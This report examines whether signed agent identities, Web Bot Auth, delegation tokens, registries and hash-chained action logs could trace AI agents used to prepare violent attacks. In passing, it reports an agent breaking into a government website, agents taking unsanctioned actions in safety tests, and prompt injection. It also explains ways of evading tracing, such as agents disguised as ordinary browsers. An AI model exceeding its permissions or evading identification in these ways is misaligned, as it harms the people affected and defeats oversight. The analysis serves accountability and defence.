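# Agent identity, bot authentication and action logs as deterrents to violent misuse

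## From an agent's action to a named person

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks using tools such as a web browser, an email account or a payment method. The user is the person whose instructions the agent follows, and the provider is the company that runs the agent and holds the user's account. Agents can now shop, make bookings, search and send messages, so someone planning an act of violence could hand part of the preparation to one.

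Three measures might make such errands traceable. A signed agent identity is a cryptographically verifiable credential that shows which agent is acting and for which person or company. Bot authentication is a check by the platform (the website or shop the agent visits) that automated traffic comes from the company it claims to come from. An action log is a timestamped record of the user's instructions and the agent's actions, linked to an account. Whether these measures would deter an attacker depends partly on how many separate records someone has to connect to get from an event on a website to a person's name.

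### What an agent does that a chatbot does not

A chatbot takes in text and returns text. Live Science's *'Autonomy always begins with something a human hands it'*, an article on who answers for agents that go wrong, describes an agent as a model that receives a goal and some tools, which might include a browser, login credentials or the ability to run code. The agent chooses a step, observes the result and uses it to choose the next one. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that a person can review text before anything happens, whereas an agent can do harm directly, with no opportunity for anyone to step in.

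Somebody who talks to a chatbot about an attack leaves a record of the conversation only with the provider. When an agent runs an errand for the attack, the platform it uses usually has a record too, showing what was done. Such an errand is a preparatory action, meaning a step towards an attack taken in the world, such as a purchase or a booking, as distinct from talk about violence. On its own, most such actions look like things that many people do for harmless reasons, which is a large part of the difficulty.

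Agents can also remove traces. When a person shops online himself, the shop sees his device and internet connection, but if an agent running on the provider's computers does the shopping, the shop sees those computers instead.

### A suspicious order

In an invented and simplified case, a user tells an agent to buy several ordinary products from an online shop. The agent, working in a browser on the provider's machines, fills in the order form and pays. Two weeks later, an employee of the shop looks through old orders, finds this combination of goods worrying and calls the police. The police then need to find out who placed the order.

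The shop has the list of goods, the time, the network address of the machine that connected, and whatever name, email address and delivery address the user gave the agent to enter. The name may be false and the address a collection point. The shop may not even know that its customer was an agent. If the software did identify itself by name, that proves little, because *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) points out that any attacker could copy the name. The paper also finds user accounts and API tokens inadequate. User accounts only keep the activities of different users' AI systems separate. API tokens, the keys that give one piece of software access to another, usually belong to a user or a device and do not identify anyone across services.

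The network operator, the company that carries the traffic, can say who held that network address at that time. Here the holder is the provider, or a data centre that rents it machines, and many users' agents may share the address. The user's own internet company could confirm that he connected to the provider that afternoon, but it would have no record of the shop.

The provider is the best placed of the four to identify the person, if it kept a log, because it can connect the instruction, the order and the account. But the suspicion arose at the shop, and the provider has little to distinguish this errand from an enormous number of others until someone gives it the shop's name and the time of the order. Even then, the account may contain only an email address and a card number.

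The payment company probably comes closest to having a real name, since banks generally check who their customers are. It can see the shop, the amount and the time, but usually not what was bought or what the agent was told to do. The cardholder may be a relative of the user or someone whose card was stolen. If the provider pays the shop and bills the user separately, the shop's payment record identifies only the provider.

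So an investigator has to take a piece of information from one company to the next, possibly across borders, to get a useful name. If the user paid with his own card and had the parcel sent home, the police could find him without the agent's identity. A person careful enough to use somebody else's card for the order was probably just as careful when he opened his account with the provider. Agent identity adds most where an action involves no payment or delivery, such as a message, an enquiry or a free booking.

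### The four links of tracing

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update*, an interim supplement to the same series of reports, give investigators two things to establish when an agent causes harm: which system was responsible, and under whose authority it was acting. For a suspicious errand it helps to divide the work more finely, into four links:

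1. Somebody notices the action.
2. The action leads to a provider.
3. The provider ties the action to an account.
4. The account leads to a person.

A trace needs all four, so the chances multiply. Write $p_1$ for the chance that somebody notices the action, and $p_2$, $p_3$ and $p_4$ for the chance that each later link holds once the ones before it have held. Then

$$P(\text{name}) = p_1 \, p_2 \, p_3 \, p_4.$$

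If each of the four links works 80% of the time (a made-up figure), the chain yields a name in about 41% of cases. Making the second link perfect raises that to about 51%. But if people notice only one preparatory action in twenty, the chain yields a name in only 5% of cases, even if the other three links always work.

Bot authentication is meant to strengthen the second link by letting the platform reliably identify which company's agent it is dealing with. A signed agent identity does the same, and can also help with the third link if the credential carries a code that the provider can look up. The action log supports the third link. Without one, a provider that receives a well-founded enquiry may be unable to find the account.

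None of the measures helps much with the first link at the shop's end. An agent can present valid credentials and still buy something alarming, so an employee or software has to flag the order as suspicious. A log can help with this link only if the provider searches it for signs of danger. The trace then starts at the provider, and the second link is unnecessary.

The fourth link depends on what the provider checked when the user signed up. Chan and colleagues consider including the results of an identity check in an agent's ID, and suggest that perhaps only government authorities should be able to see them. If a user signs up under a false name and the provider doesn't catch it, even a valid signature and a complete log will lead only to that false name.

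All of this assumes a provider. Chan and colleagues distinguish centralised deployment, in which companies run AI systems for users, from decentralised deployment, in which users run them on their own or rented machines. In the decentralised case, the second link has no provider to lead to, and no independent record supports the third. Decentralised deployment will remain possible because, as Bengio and colleagues note in the 2026 report, developers cannot recall a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) once the public has downloaded them.

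Finding the person behind an account doesn't show that he wanted what the agent did. Agents sometimes exceed their instructions. Live Science describes an OpenAI agent that was supposed to research public healthcare spending and broke into an Australian government website after it met obstacles. The same article reports tests by Britain's AI Security Institute in which agents took unsanctioned actions in the real world in 10 of 122 runs. Those were cybersecurity tests, some of them misconfigured, so the rate is weak evidence of how often agents do this in everyday tasks. An outsider can also take over an agent by prompt injection, which means planting instructions in a web page or database that the agent will read.

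For that reason, a useful log has to record the user's instructions as well as the agent's actions. In the shop example, a log that contained only the order would let the user claim, sometimes truthfully, that the agent had misunderstood him. The log also cannot rely on the agent's own account of events. Loris Degioanni, the founder of the security company Sysdig, told Live Science that oversight has to use records that nobody can modify.

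### Deterring, intercepting and investigating

If all four links hold, the resulting record can serve three different purposes. Deterrence means that a person decides not to act because of the consequences they expect, as when the user in the example never places the order because he knows it would lead back to him. Interception means stopping a person before an attack because a record or an alert revealed the plan, as when the employee rings the police and they arrive in time. Investigation takes place after an attack, when detectives use the order to work out who prepared it and how.

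An investigation needs the record to survive until somebody asks for it, whether or not the user knew the record existed. Police who already have a suspect can also work backwards along the chain, from his name to his accounts. Interception, by contrast, depends on speed, above all at the first link. If the shop takes two weeks to look at its orders, even a perfect trace may arrive too late.

An action log can deter only users who believe, before they act, that it exists. A secret log therefore deters nobody, though people may be deterred by a log they wrongly believe exists. Users also have to care about being identified. Someone who expects to die in an attack, or who wants the world to know his name, may not care that an order can be traced to him.

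A provider's records may help to convict an attacker, but they evidently did not deter him. A drop in suspicious tasks carried out by agents also doesn't show that anyone has given up on violence, because a person may decide against using the agent and place the order himself, or switch to a model on his own computer. The main question here is whether traceability deters people from using agents to prepare violence. Interception and investigation are covered where they are relevant to that question, though they could justify keeping records even if traceability had no deterrent effect.

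### The 2024 proposal for AI IDs, and the verdict so far

In 2024 Chan and colleagues proposed a framework for giving individual AI systems IDs. They were concerned that a user may be unable to check a system's safety certificates, and that an investigator may not know whom to investigate after an incident. They compared the IDs to an aircraft's tail number, which an inspector can use to look up that aircraft's maintenance and incident history. They wanted a similar ID for each "instance" of an AI system, roughly one user's session with it.

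Chan and colleagues mention deterrence only briefly. They write that an ID could "track and disincentivize abuse" if platforms let AI systems that show one skip CAPTCHAs (the puzzles that keep bots out). They give more space to an example of tracing, in which a user tells an agent to run a personalised influence campaign and the agent creates many more agents, each aimed at one person. If every new agent's ID pointed back to the original, investigators could resolve the misuse more easily.

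They recommended only limited experimentation and thought IDs were most warranted where AI systems make financial transactions or contact real people. They suggested that platforms might slow down agents that show no ID but should still let them in. This is a sensible way to introduce an untested system, but anyone who would rather not be traced can simply use an agent without an ID and accept slower service.

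By November 2025 there were also proposals for digital identities that others could verify and audit, and for systems in which users set an agent's permissions and an auditable log records its activities. Bengio and colleagues reviewed these and the 2024 proposal in the second key update. They concluded that the frameworks were at an early stage and that it was too early to assess whether they would be effective or practical at scale. They listed the cost of implementation, compatibility with existing systems, and resistance to tampering or circumvention as unsolved problems. By "effective" they meant effective at establishing accountability, and their passage on agent identity does not discuss whether the frameworks would deter violence.

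The next full edition, published in February 2026, does not revise that judgement. When discussing tools for tracing AI systems, Bengio and colleagues write one sentence about agent identity, noting that some developers are working towards protocols for identifying and verifying agents when they deal with outside systems. They could hardly have said much more, since the edition covers evidence published before December 2025. Agents have spread since then, and Singapore AISI's *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites their increasing deployment and capabilities among the reasons for updating its research agenda. The verdict of "too early" therefore appears to stand, but it rests on evidence that is now almost a year old.

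## How agents prove who they act for

The judgment that agent identity was too new to assess rests on evidence from 2025, and some designs have since become much more concrete. On 1 September 2026, a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, adopted a draft protocol called Web Bot Auth. A few days earlier, three researchers had published a plan for a registry of agents. The registry would bring an investigator much closer to a person, because it would record who is legally responsible for the agent, whereas a Web Bot Auth signature leads to a company.

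### Signing a web request

*HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), the current text of Web Bot Auth, argues that websites need a better way to recognise bots than the ones they use now. Most software sends a user-agent string, a line of text containing its name, but anyone can copy that line. Some providers publish the network addresses their agents use, but many agents run on rented cloud machines, where the cloud company owns the address and little ties it to the provider renting it. A provider could also agree a secret password with every website, though the password would become less secure as more sites held it.

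A digital signature avoids these problems. In the invented case of the suspicious shop order, the provider would begin, before any user turned up, by generating a pair of keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. The holder of the private key can compute a signature $s$ for a message $m$, and anybody with the public key can check it:

$$s = \mathrm{Sign}(k_{\text{private}}, m), \qquad \mathrm{Verify}(k_{\text{public}}, m, s) = \text{true}.$$

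Nobody without the private key can in practice produce an $s$ that passes the check for a new message. The provider puts the public key in a key directory, a small file at a fixed address on its website.

When the user asks for the goods, the agent's browser writes an ordinary web request and adds three headers, which are lines of information sent ahead of the request's contents. With invented names and shortened values, the result might look like this:

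```
POST /orders HTTP/1.1
Host: shop.example
Signature-Agent: a1="https://provider.example"
Signature-Input: a1=("@authority" "signature-agent";key="a1");
    created=1790000000;expires=1790000300;
    keyid="k7Qd...";tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: a1=:mZ4x...:
```

The `Signature-Agent` header gives the website where the provider publishes its keys. `Signature-Input` lists the parts of the request that the signature covers, in this case the shop's domain name (`@authority`) and the `Signature-Agent` header. It also contains the signing and expiry times in seconds since 1970, a fingerprint of the public key, and a tag that identifies the protocol. This signature is valid for five minutes, and Meunier and Major recommend a maximum of 24 hours. The agent joins the listed parts into one text, signs it and puts the result in the `Signature` header.

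The shop, or a company that filters its traffic, then checks the signature. The checker looks for a key it already holds for `provider.example`. If it has none, it fetches the directory over an encrypted connection and picks the key with the matching fingerprint. It then rebuilds the signed text from the request it received, verifies the signature and makes sure the signature hasn't expired. If somebody altered the domain name or the provider's address on the way, the rebuilt text won't match the signed text and the check will fail.

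Meunier and Major want platforms to distinguish three results: verified, invalid and unverified. A request is unverified if, for example, the provider's directory is offline, which isn't evidence that the sender did anything wrong.

This check could lead the police to the wrong company if a shop looks up keys by fingerprint alone. Suppose an attacker publishes a key on his own website and the shop stores it. He then signs a request with that key but writes `provider.example` in the `Signature-Agent` header. The shop will find his key, accept the signature and blame the provider, which has no way of noticing. Meunier and Major therefore require platforms to look up the web address and the key as a pair.

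### What the shop learns from the signature

After a successful check, the shop knows that someone holding a key published at `provider.example` signed the request. That address normally belongs to the provider, so the signature identifies the company running the agent but not the user. Requests from all of the agent's customers carry the same address, and Meunier and Major place the authentication of human users outside the protocol's scope.

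They also have a privacy reason for identifying the company rather than the user. A key tied to one person would expose personal information and let websites track that person, so they suggest keys that stand for a role, a company or an automated service. They advise against long-lived identifiers that are unique across the whole web, and against signing information that would let websites link a person's activity across sites. These precautions are sensible for a protocol that will mostly carry harmless traffic, but they leave identifying the user entirely to the provider.

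The provider has to find the account from the shop's name and the time. This should be easy for a single order at a small shop if the provider kept a log. A large marketplace may receive many requests from the same provider in the same second, and then the signature above would not distinguish between users.

The signature is also weak evidence of what was ordered, because it covers neither the page requested nor the contents of the order. Meunier and Major warn that anyone who sees such a request can reuse its signature for a different request to the same shop until the signature expires. The shop could show that the provider's agent had signed a request to it, but not which goods the agent had ordered. An agent can fix this by also signing the method, the path and a digest of the contents (a short fingerprint that changes if the contents do). The draft leaves the digest optional because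 most automated requests, unlike orders, only fetch a page.

Delay can also make the check harder to repeat. Providers are supposed to replace their keys and remove expired ones from the directory, and a sample key in the draft is valid for 30 days. The employee in the invented case called the police after two weeks, but anyone repeating the check months later may need the shop to have saved the public key as well as the headers.

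### Who signs, and who checks

Web Bot Auth is still a draft. The IETF lists Meunier and Major's text as an active working-group document, intended for the standards track, that expires on 5 March 2027. The draft can change at any time and has already changed considerably. Earlier versions used a different format for the `Signature-Agent` header, and some deployments still send the old format.

Companies have started using it anyway. Meunier works at Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, and Major works at Google. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, lists Cloudflare and Vercel among the early backers on the web platform side, along with Browserbase, which supplies infrastructure for agents.

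Cloudflare's *The age of agents* describes a list of "signed agents" that Cloudflare recognises by their Web Bot Auth signatures. The list is separate from its older programme for "verified bots". Cloudflare's own URL Scanner, which inspects web addresses, counts as a verified bot because its owner directs the traffic, but the rented browser service it runs on does not, because customers decide what that service does. This matters for tracing because the company that signs may know very little about the customer's task.

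If an agent company rents its browsers, the signature on the suspicious order may lead the police to the browser company. The browser company then has to identify its customer, and that customer has to find the user. The protocol allows two signatures on one request, one from the agent and one from the remote browser, so that the shop can see both companies. Meunier and Major add that the browser's signature shows only that it forwarded a request bearing the agent's signature, not that the agent authorised the browser to act for it.

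*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), the best available count, found that only one of 30 prominent agents, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, signed its requests. Seven published stable user-agent strings and network address ranges that a website could check. Six explicitly used Chrome-like user-agent strings with residential or local network addresses, which made them look like people browsing from home. The developers of one agent, Browser Use, advertised that it could get past anti-bot systems and browse "like a human".

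When the index was compiled, a platform could trace an agent by its signature for one product out of 30. The share of requests that are signed may be different, since a widely used agent may produce much more traffic than the others. More agents may also sign now, because the index appeared in February 2026 and mostly describes products from 2025.

A valid signature also doesn't show that an AI agent did the work. Xu and Li (2026), in *Proof-of-Agentness*, point out that an ordinary script can use an authenticated agent identity too. This matters less for tracing a violent plan than for their purpose of keeping junk traffic away from services built for agents, because the signature leads to the same company either way. But if a script sent the request, the company's log may contain no conversation or instructions.

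### Tokens that name both the user and the agent

Delegated credentials identify the user's account as well as the agent. They build on OAuth, the standard behind the screens where people allow an app to read their calendar or post to their account. The user logs in and approves certain permissions. A server then issues a token, which the agent presents with its requests.

An invented token for the shop might contain the following:

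```
{
  "iss": "https://login.shop.example",
  "sub": "customer-48213",
  "act": { "sub": "https://provider.example/agent" },
  "scope": "orders:write",
  "exp": 1790000900
}
```

The `iss` entry identifies the server that issued the token, `sub` (subject) identifies the user who gave permission, and `act` (actor) identifies the agent that received it. The other two entries limit what the agent may do and for how long. The issuer signs the whole token, so the agent can't replace the customer number with somebody else's.

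South contrasts this with impersonation, in which an agent uses the user's access and the platform can't tell the two apart. Many systems today record an agent's request as if the user had made it. South regards that as a serious gap in accountability and wants services to log both who authorised an action and which agent carried it out.

Even when an agent impersonates its user, though, investigators of a violent plan may still be able to find the right person. If the agent places an order through the user's own shop account, the shop already has a customer number and perhaps a name and delivery address. An `act` entry would also show that an agent placed the order and which provider to ask for its log. That could matter if the user claims that the agent misunderstood him, but it adds little to the chance of finding him.

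The shop learns the customer number and the agent's identity from this token. The issuer knows who authorized which agent, and the provider knows which of its users connected the account. None of them necessarily knows the user's legal name.

The method also needs an account, and a guest order, an email enquiry or a free booking may involve no login. Browser agents are a further problem because they use the same buttons and forms as people. South notes that they bypass the authorisation controls built for software and that platforms find it nearly impossible to distinguish their actions from the user's.

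Web Bot Auth was partly a response to this problem, but its signature doesn't carry the user's permission. *terms.txt* (2026), a proposal for websites to set terms for agents, lists a delegation token format among the things Web Bot Auth still needs and existing working-group charters don't cover. There are attempts to link signatures to delegation. Pauly (2026), in a message asking the IETF's HTTP working group whether to adopt another draft, describes a header that could deliver a signer's public key in four ways. One uses a delegation token, and another uses a pseudonymous key with no named owner. The header could therefore help a platform identify the user or keep the user hidden, depending on which option the agent used.

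Tracing becomes harder when one agent passes part of a job to another, because the platform at the end of the chain must be able to verify every step back to the original user. South describes two ways to do this. Each agent can ask a central server for a new token with narrower permissions, which makes cancellation easier but slows the process. Alternatively, some token formats let an agent narrow a token's permissions and pass it on without contacting the issuer. The issuer then has no direct view of where the permission went, and South calls cancelling such tokens a largely unsolved problem.

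Open registration can undermine the chain as well. The Model Context Protocol, a widely adopted standard for connecting AI models to outside tools, has relied on a method that lets any software register with a server and receive credentials. South warns that this creates large numbers of anonymous clients that have working credentials but no link to a real developer or organisation.

Two payment protocols described in the white paper come closer to recording who a potential attacker was and what he asked for. Google's Agent Payments Protocol records the user's instruction in a signed "intent mandate" and his approval of a particular purchase in a signed "cart mandate". If he authorised the task in advance, the agent can produce the cart mandate itself, but only for a purchase that meets his conditions exactly. An investigator could compare the two mandates to see whether the agent bought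 what the user asked for.

KYAPay, the other protocol, deals with an agent's first visit to a shop where the user has no account. It extends bank-style identity checks to agents and combines the verified identity with payment details in a single token. That would fill much of the gap left by a guest order. It would not help with errands that involve no payment, and a user who wanted to stay unknown would have good reason to pay another way.

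South also claims that clear audit trails discourage malicious actions by agents. The white paper describes this as a benefit of good practice but includes no test of whether the people instructing the agents change their behaviour.

### An ID for one session

A company signature may cover millions of users, and a customer number works only at one shop. The IDs that Chan and colleagues proposed in 2024 would identify a single session across every service the agent visits. The basic version joins two codes as `system:instance`. Everyone using the same AI system would share the first code, and each session would have its own second code.

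The ID would also contain or link to attributes, which Chan and colleagues define as any information that could be useful to somebody dealing with the agent. They suggest three for a first version: the developer's documentation of the system, a database of incidents involving it, and the IDs of any sessions that created the current session or were created by it. They leave out the user's identity because they think an identifier for the user may be appropriate only where the stakes are high, such as when a company's AI system operates critical infrastructure.

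They divide the recipients of an ID into primary parties, who get it when they deal with the agent, and secondary parties such as auditors and regulators, who get it from records or from somebody else. In the shop example, the shop would be a primary party and would learn which system and session placed the order. It could also look up the system's documentation and incidents. The provider could connect the session to an account. The police would normally start with the code in the shop's records and would need the provider to tell them whose session it was.

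A session code solves the problem of the busy marketplace because the shop can give the provider the exact string to search for, so the provider no longer has to match orders by time. An investigator can also use the code to connect orders at different shops if the agent used one session for all of them. A provider could try something similar within Web Bot Auth, which lets an agent sign extra headers, but using the same code at different shops would conflict with the draft's advice on tracking.

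Chan and colleagues use an example of scam phone calls to show how links between sessions can help identify a user. A user tells an agent to make the calls, and the agent creates sub-agents with several different providers. The telephone company stores each sub-agent's ID with its record of the call. When victims complain, the police use the IDs to find the providers and, perhaps with a warrant, obtain their logs. The police can then follow the links between sessions from the sub-agents back to the original agent and its user.

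They expect only a modest benefit. Police could already try to trace the calls through network addresses and internet companies, so the IDs might only save time. The user could also choose providers that don't issue IDs. The telephone company could respond by refusing service to any agent without one, but that would help only if it could recognise agents.

The links are also easy to break. A user can copy the text of one session into a new one, and the provider may not connect the two. A user can also write a program that combines the answers of two agents from different providers, so that neither provider sees the whole task. Chan and colleagues say that providers could compare the inputs of a user's sessions for similarities, but they consider such invasive measures suitable only for high-stakes settings.

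Someone with an ID could also lend it to another person, or use it to buy something and hand over the goods, as an adult can buy alcohol for a teenager. Chan and colleagues think the lender might hesitate because misuse would damage the ID's reputation. That seems a weak deterrent for someone who opened an account to use it only once.

### A registry that knows whom to contact

The plan by Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) comes closest to identifying a person. It grew out of an August 2026 workshop where 25 people from universities, AI companies, standards bodies and regulators discussed how to hold agents accountable. Hadfield is a professor at Johns Hopkins University, and Hendrycks and Wu work at the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation.

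Their scheme first requires an agent to attach itself, through a registry run by a third party, to a principal, the person or company legally responsible for it. The agent then receives a "pairwise pseudonymous identifier", a code that stands for the agent and its principal without revealing who the principal is. They compare the identifier to a licence plate, which means little to a passer-by but lets the authorities find the car's owner.

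The word "pairwise" comes from existing login standards, in which each website receives a different code for the same user. A registry could produce such codes with a secret key $K$ and a keyed function $F$:

$$\text{code} = F_K(\text{agent}, \text{platform}).$$

This is one possible construction, and Hadfield and colleagues don't prescribe a formula. It prevents two platforms from combining their records by comparing codes, but the registry can still recognise that both codes belong to the same agent.

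That protects ordinary users from tracking across the web, but it also makes preparation harder to see when it is spread across several shops. Suppose a person's agent buys one ingredient or component at each of five shops. Each shop sees a different code and a harmless order. The registry could connect the codes, but it wouldn't normally know what the agent bought. It might not know the agent had visited a shop unless the shop asked it about the code.

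Besides the code, the agent has a profile in a registry. Hadfield and colleagues want every profile to identify the principal, state what the agent may do and who approved that scope, and include an "agent bill of materials" that lists the models behind the agent, the tests run on them and the provider's identity. A profile could also contain industry-specific details or a general description of the agent's goal. If the user wrote that description, a person planning an attack would write something innocent.

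Each platform decides whether to ignore identity, confirm only that the agent has a valid code, or ask the registry for particular parts of the profile. A shop selling socks would probably ignore identity. Before making a large transfer, a bank might ask for proof of authorisation or the principal's name. Hadfield and colleagues want stricter requirements for more consequential actions, such as opening a bank account, renting AI chips and synthesising biological materials.

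Many of the purchases and bookings that precede an attack are nothing like those examples. A system with optional checks would put them in the lowest tier, where the shop may not record a code at all. The scheme would work better for goods that are already controlled, but sellers of those goods often have other reasons to ask who the buyer is.

Sensitive information would go into what Hadfield and colleagues call a data escrow, held by a neutral third party. If the agent's actions had caused harm, the third party would disclose some or all of the information under due process of law. The platform would therefore see a code and perhaps selected facts, while the registry or escrow holder would have the link to the principal, which courts and investigators could obtain through a legal request.

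The condition about harm fits an investigation after the event but is awkward for interception, because a suspicious order has not yet hurt anybody. If the escrow rules followed that wording strictly, the police in the invented case couldn't ask for the name until after an attack. Legislators or registries could write a broader rule that covered a credible threat, but they would also have to decide how much suspicion was enough, and the proposal doesn't settle that.

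It also gives no procedure for checking who the principal is. Hadfield and colleagues say that the plan could start with existing standards and voluntary adoption by industry, without new laws or a new government body. That would make it quicker to begin, but it could also leave several registries with different standards of proof, and a person who wanted to hide would pick the registry with the weakest standard.

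### When nobody can look up the name

Anonymous credentials take nearly the opposite approach to the registry. They let people prove a fact about themselves, such as being over 18, without revealing who they are. South discusses them as a way to ease the conflict between accountability and privacy, for example by letting an agent prove that it has permission to see medical data without disclosing its identity.

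An issuer first checks the holder and signs a set of facts about him. Call those facts $a$ and the signature $\sigma$. Later the holder gives the platform a zero-knowledge proof, a piece of mathematics that establishes a statement without revealing the information behind it. The statement is:

$$\text{there exist } a \text{ and } \sigma \text{ such that } \mathrm{Verify}(k_{\text{issuer}}, a, \sigma) = \text{true and } P(a) \text{ holds},$$

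where $P$ is the property in question, such as an age above 18. The platform learns that the statement is true. It sees neither the holder's name nor the signature that would let it recognise him next time.

The term "privacy-preserving" can describe both systems that prevent tracing and systems that allow it. In the first kind, a credential's issuer may know who the holder is but be unable to tell which purchase the holder made. In the strongest designs, this is true even if the issuer and the platform pool their records, so a court order wouldn't help because nobody would have the information. Under the plan by Hadfield and colleagues, the registry keeps the connection between the code and the principal, so an investigator can still trace a registered agent.

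Designers can add a key that lets an authority identify the holder of an anonymous credential. Users then have to trust that authority much as they would trust a registry.

An agent might also give the shop an anonymous proof of age while its provider kept an ordinary log of the errand. The proof would not identify the user, but the shop could ask the provider about the order if the agent had signed its request with Web Bot Auth. The user's anonymity would depend on everything the agent sent, including delivery and payment details, and on what the provider stored.

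### Valid signatures from people who lie

Chan and colleagues set out four conditions for relying on an ID. It must be unaltered, come from the author it names, and belong to the agent that presents it, and the recipient must have grounds to trust the author. Cryptography can verify the first two. For the third, it can bind an ID to a particular output or request, so that an attacker can't simply copy the ID onto his own agent. It can't establish that the author is trustworthy or that the information in the ID is true.

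A registry can sign a false name as easily as a real one. The "Signature Agent Card", a companion to Web Bot Auth described in IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), has the same problem. It is a file in which a signer publishes information about itself, such as its identity, its purpose and how often it expects to send requests. The card makes these claims easy to find, but a platform needs another way to check whether they are true.

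Providers also have to keep their private keys secret, because requests signed with a stolen key pass the check just as the provider's own do. Web Bot Auth has no way to revoke a key immediately. The provider can remove the key from its directory, but platforms may go on accepting it until their stored copy of the directory expires. The sample directory in the draft allows them to keep a copy for one day. Meunier and Major forbid signatures based on shared secrets, partly because two parties who hold the same secret can each blame the other for a message.

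A stolen user account is probably the more common danger. The thief wouldn't need a key, because the provider would sign his requests like any other user's. The shop would see a valid signature and the provider would find a real account, so the police might visit the wrong person. Chan and colleagues warn that false accusations could fall on people who lack the means to show what went wrong, and that investigators shouldn't rely on an ID as their only evidence.

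The larger gap is that signing is voluntary. Meunier and Major write that their protocol "targets honest clients that want to be recognised across requests". An agent can also abandon one web address and set up another. Someone who runs his own agent on a self-hosted model could register a domain, publish a key there and sign every request correctly, but the signature would lead to a website he controlled and could delete the next day.

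Honest providers may also have reasons to avoid identifying their agents. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) reports a census of 555 sites on 30 September 2026 in which three of four merchants refused a declared agent. All the requests came from one network location in Canada, so some sites may have objected to that location. The agents also only declared themselves, and merchants might be more willing to accept a cryptographic signature. But if sites refuse honest agents, developers will be tempted to make their agents look like Chrome.

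Chan and colleagues suggest that certain high-stakes services could require IDs from AI systems. A platform could likewise require agents to sign their requests, but it would first have to recognise the agents that don't. Meunier and Major stress that a platform can't tell from a missing signature whether the sender is a person or a machine, because most web requests are unsigned. A shop that refused all unsigned requests would shut out its human customers.

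Behaviour may help to distinguish people, simple bots and AI agents. Xu and Li compared 720 visits to shopping sites by twelve people, six configurations of simple bots and three of AI agents. Four classifiers, using features such as the pattern of requests and interactions, reached an average accuracy of 95.8% on tasks they hadn't seen in training. The result is promising for a small experiment, but at that rate a busy shop might still misjudge many customers. Even with a correct classification, the shop would know that an agent had placed the order but not whose agent it was.

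## What providers log, keep and hand to police

A shop usually can't find out whose agent placed an order, so the police have to ask the agent's provider. What they get depends on whether the provider recorded what the agent did, whether it still has the record, and how much it knows about the account holder. Providers of consumer agents mostly set their own policies on these matters, with few legal requirements.

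### What an agent log has to contain

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) uses "harness" for the software that turns a model's output into actions and passes the outcomes back to the model. The harness is the best place to write a log because it handles both the agent's commands and the replies to them.

To reconstruct an agent's action, an investigator needs the user's instruction, the tool call (the exact command, including the contents of any form), the result, the time, the agent instance and the account. The result shows whether, for example, a shop rejected an order, and the time lets the investigator match the log entry to the shop's records. Each instance needs its own code because one user can run several sessions at once. If an agent starts a second agent, the second agent's log entries should also include the first agent's code.

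The log should also show which credential the agent used, for example whether it ordered as a guest or through the user's shop account. Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026), in *Who Governs the Machine?*, treat every tool call as an authenticated action under the agent's own identity. They also warn that individually authorised steps may add up to an outcome that nobody approved. Their subject is company security, but purchases spread across several shops create much the same problem. Only a log that keeps the steps of an errand together would reveal the pattern.

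An incomplete log can become an issue in court. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) describes the arrest of a Brazilian farmer suspected of discussing with ChatGPT plans to kill his son and attack police officers. His lawyer denies his guilt and argues that OpenAI gave investigators only the farmer's queries, without ChatGPT's replies. If a provider handed over only a user's instructions to an agent, the record would omit everything the agent did.

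### Making changes to a log detectable

An intruder or a dishonest employee could alter a log, and a suspect's lawyer may suggest that somebody did. Hash chaining makes later changes detectable. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short fingerprint, and changing a single character of the text produces a completely different fingerprint. In a chain, each entry's hash covers the entry itself and the hash of the entry before it:

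$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \parallel e_i),$$

where $e_i$ is the entry, $h_{i-1}$ is the previous hash, $H$ is the hash function and the two bars mean that the texts on either side are joined together. For the suspicious order, a log might look like this, with invented hashes shortened to four characters:

```
Entry 1   14:02:10   account 7731   session a41f
          instruction: order the five items on the list from shop.example
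          previous: 0000   hash: 9c2e

Entry 2   14:03:42   account 7731   session a41f
          tool call: submit order form, five items, guest checkout
          previous: 9c2e   hash: 51b7

Entry 3   14:03:44   account 7731   session a41f
          result: order 88213 accepted
          previous: 51b7   hash: e08d
```

Suppose an employee later changes "five" to "two" in entry 1, so that the agent appears to have ignored the user's instruction. Anyone who recomputes that entry's hash will get, say, `3d70` instead of `9c2e`. If the employee writes the new hash into entry 1, it won't match the "previous" value in entry 2. Correcting entry 2 changes its hash too, which breaks the link to entry 3. The employee can repair all three entries, but the chain will then end in a hash other than `e08d`.

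That exposes him only if someone else has a copy of `e08d`. A provider could, for instance, send its latest hash to an outside party every hour. Without an outside copy, anyone who controls the whole log can rebuild the chain and leave no trace. He can also delete entry 3, because the first two entries form a valid chain on their own.

The chain can't correct an entry that was wrong from the start, so if the harness recorded the wrong account, the hashes will preserve that error.

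A provider that chains its log entries doesn't have to keep the text of every entry. It can erase the text of entry 1 and keep the hash, and entries 2 and 3 will still pass the check. Someone could still work out the erased text by hashing many likely instructions until one matched. Providers can prevent this by adding a random string to each entry before hashing it and erasing the string along with the text.

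### How long the record lasts

In 2025, an ordinary ChatGPT conversation stayed in the user's account until they deleted it. OpenAI then removed it from its systems within 30 days, unless it had a legal or security reason to keep it. For Operator, its first browser agent, OpenAI could keep deleted data for up to 90 days, including the screenshots the agent took as it worked. By default, OpenAI kept prompts and responses from products that other companies built on its models for up to 30 days to check for abuse. Approved business customers could arrange zero data retention, under which OpenAI did not store their prompts and responses after answering.

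Anthropic's retention periods depended more on what the user had agreed to. From autumn 2025, it could keep consumers' chats for up to five years if they let it train models on them, and for 30 days otherwise. It generally deleted business customers' data within 30 days and offered some of them zero retention. But if its systems flagged a conversation as a breach of its usage policy, Anthropic could keep the text for two years and the safety scores for seven. Both companies revise their terms, so an investigator needs the periods that applied on the day the agent acted.

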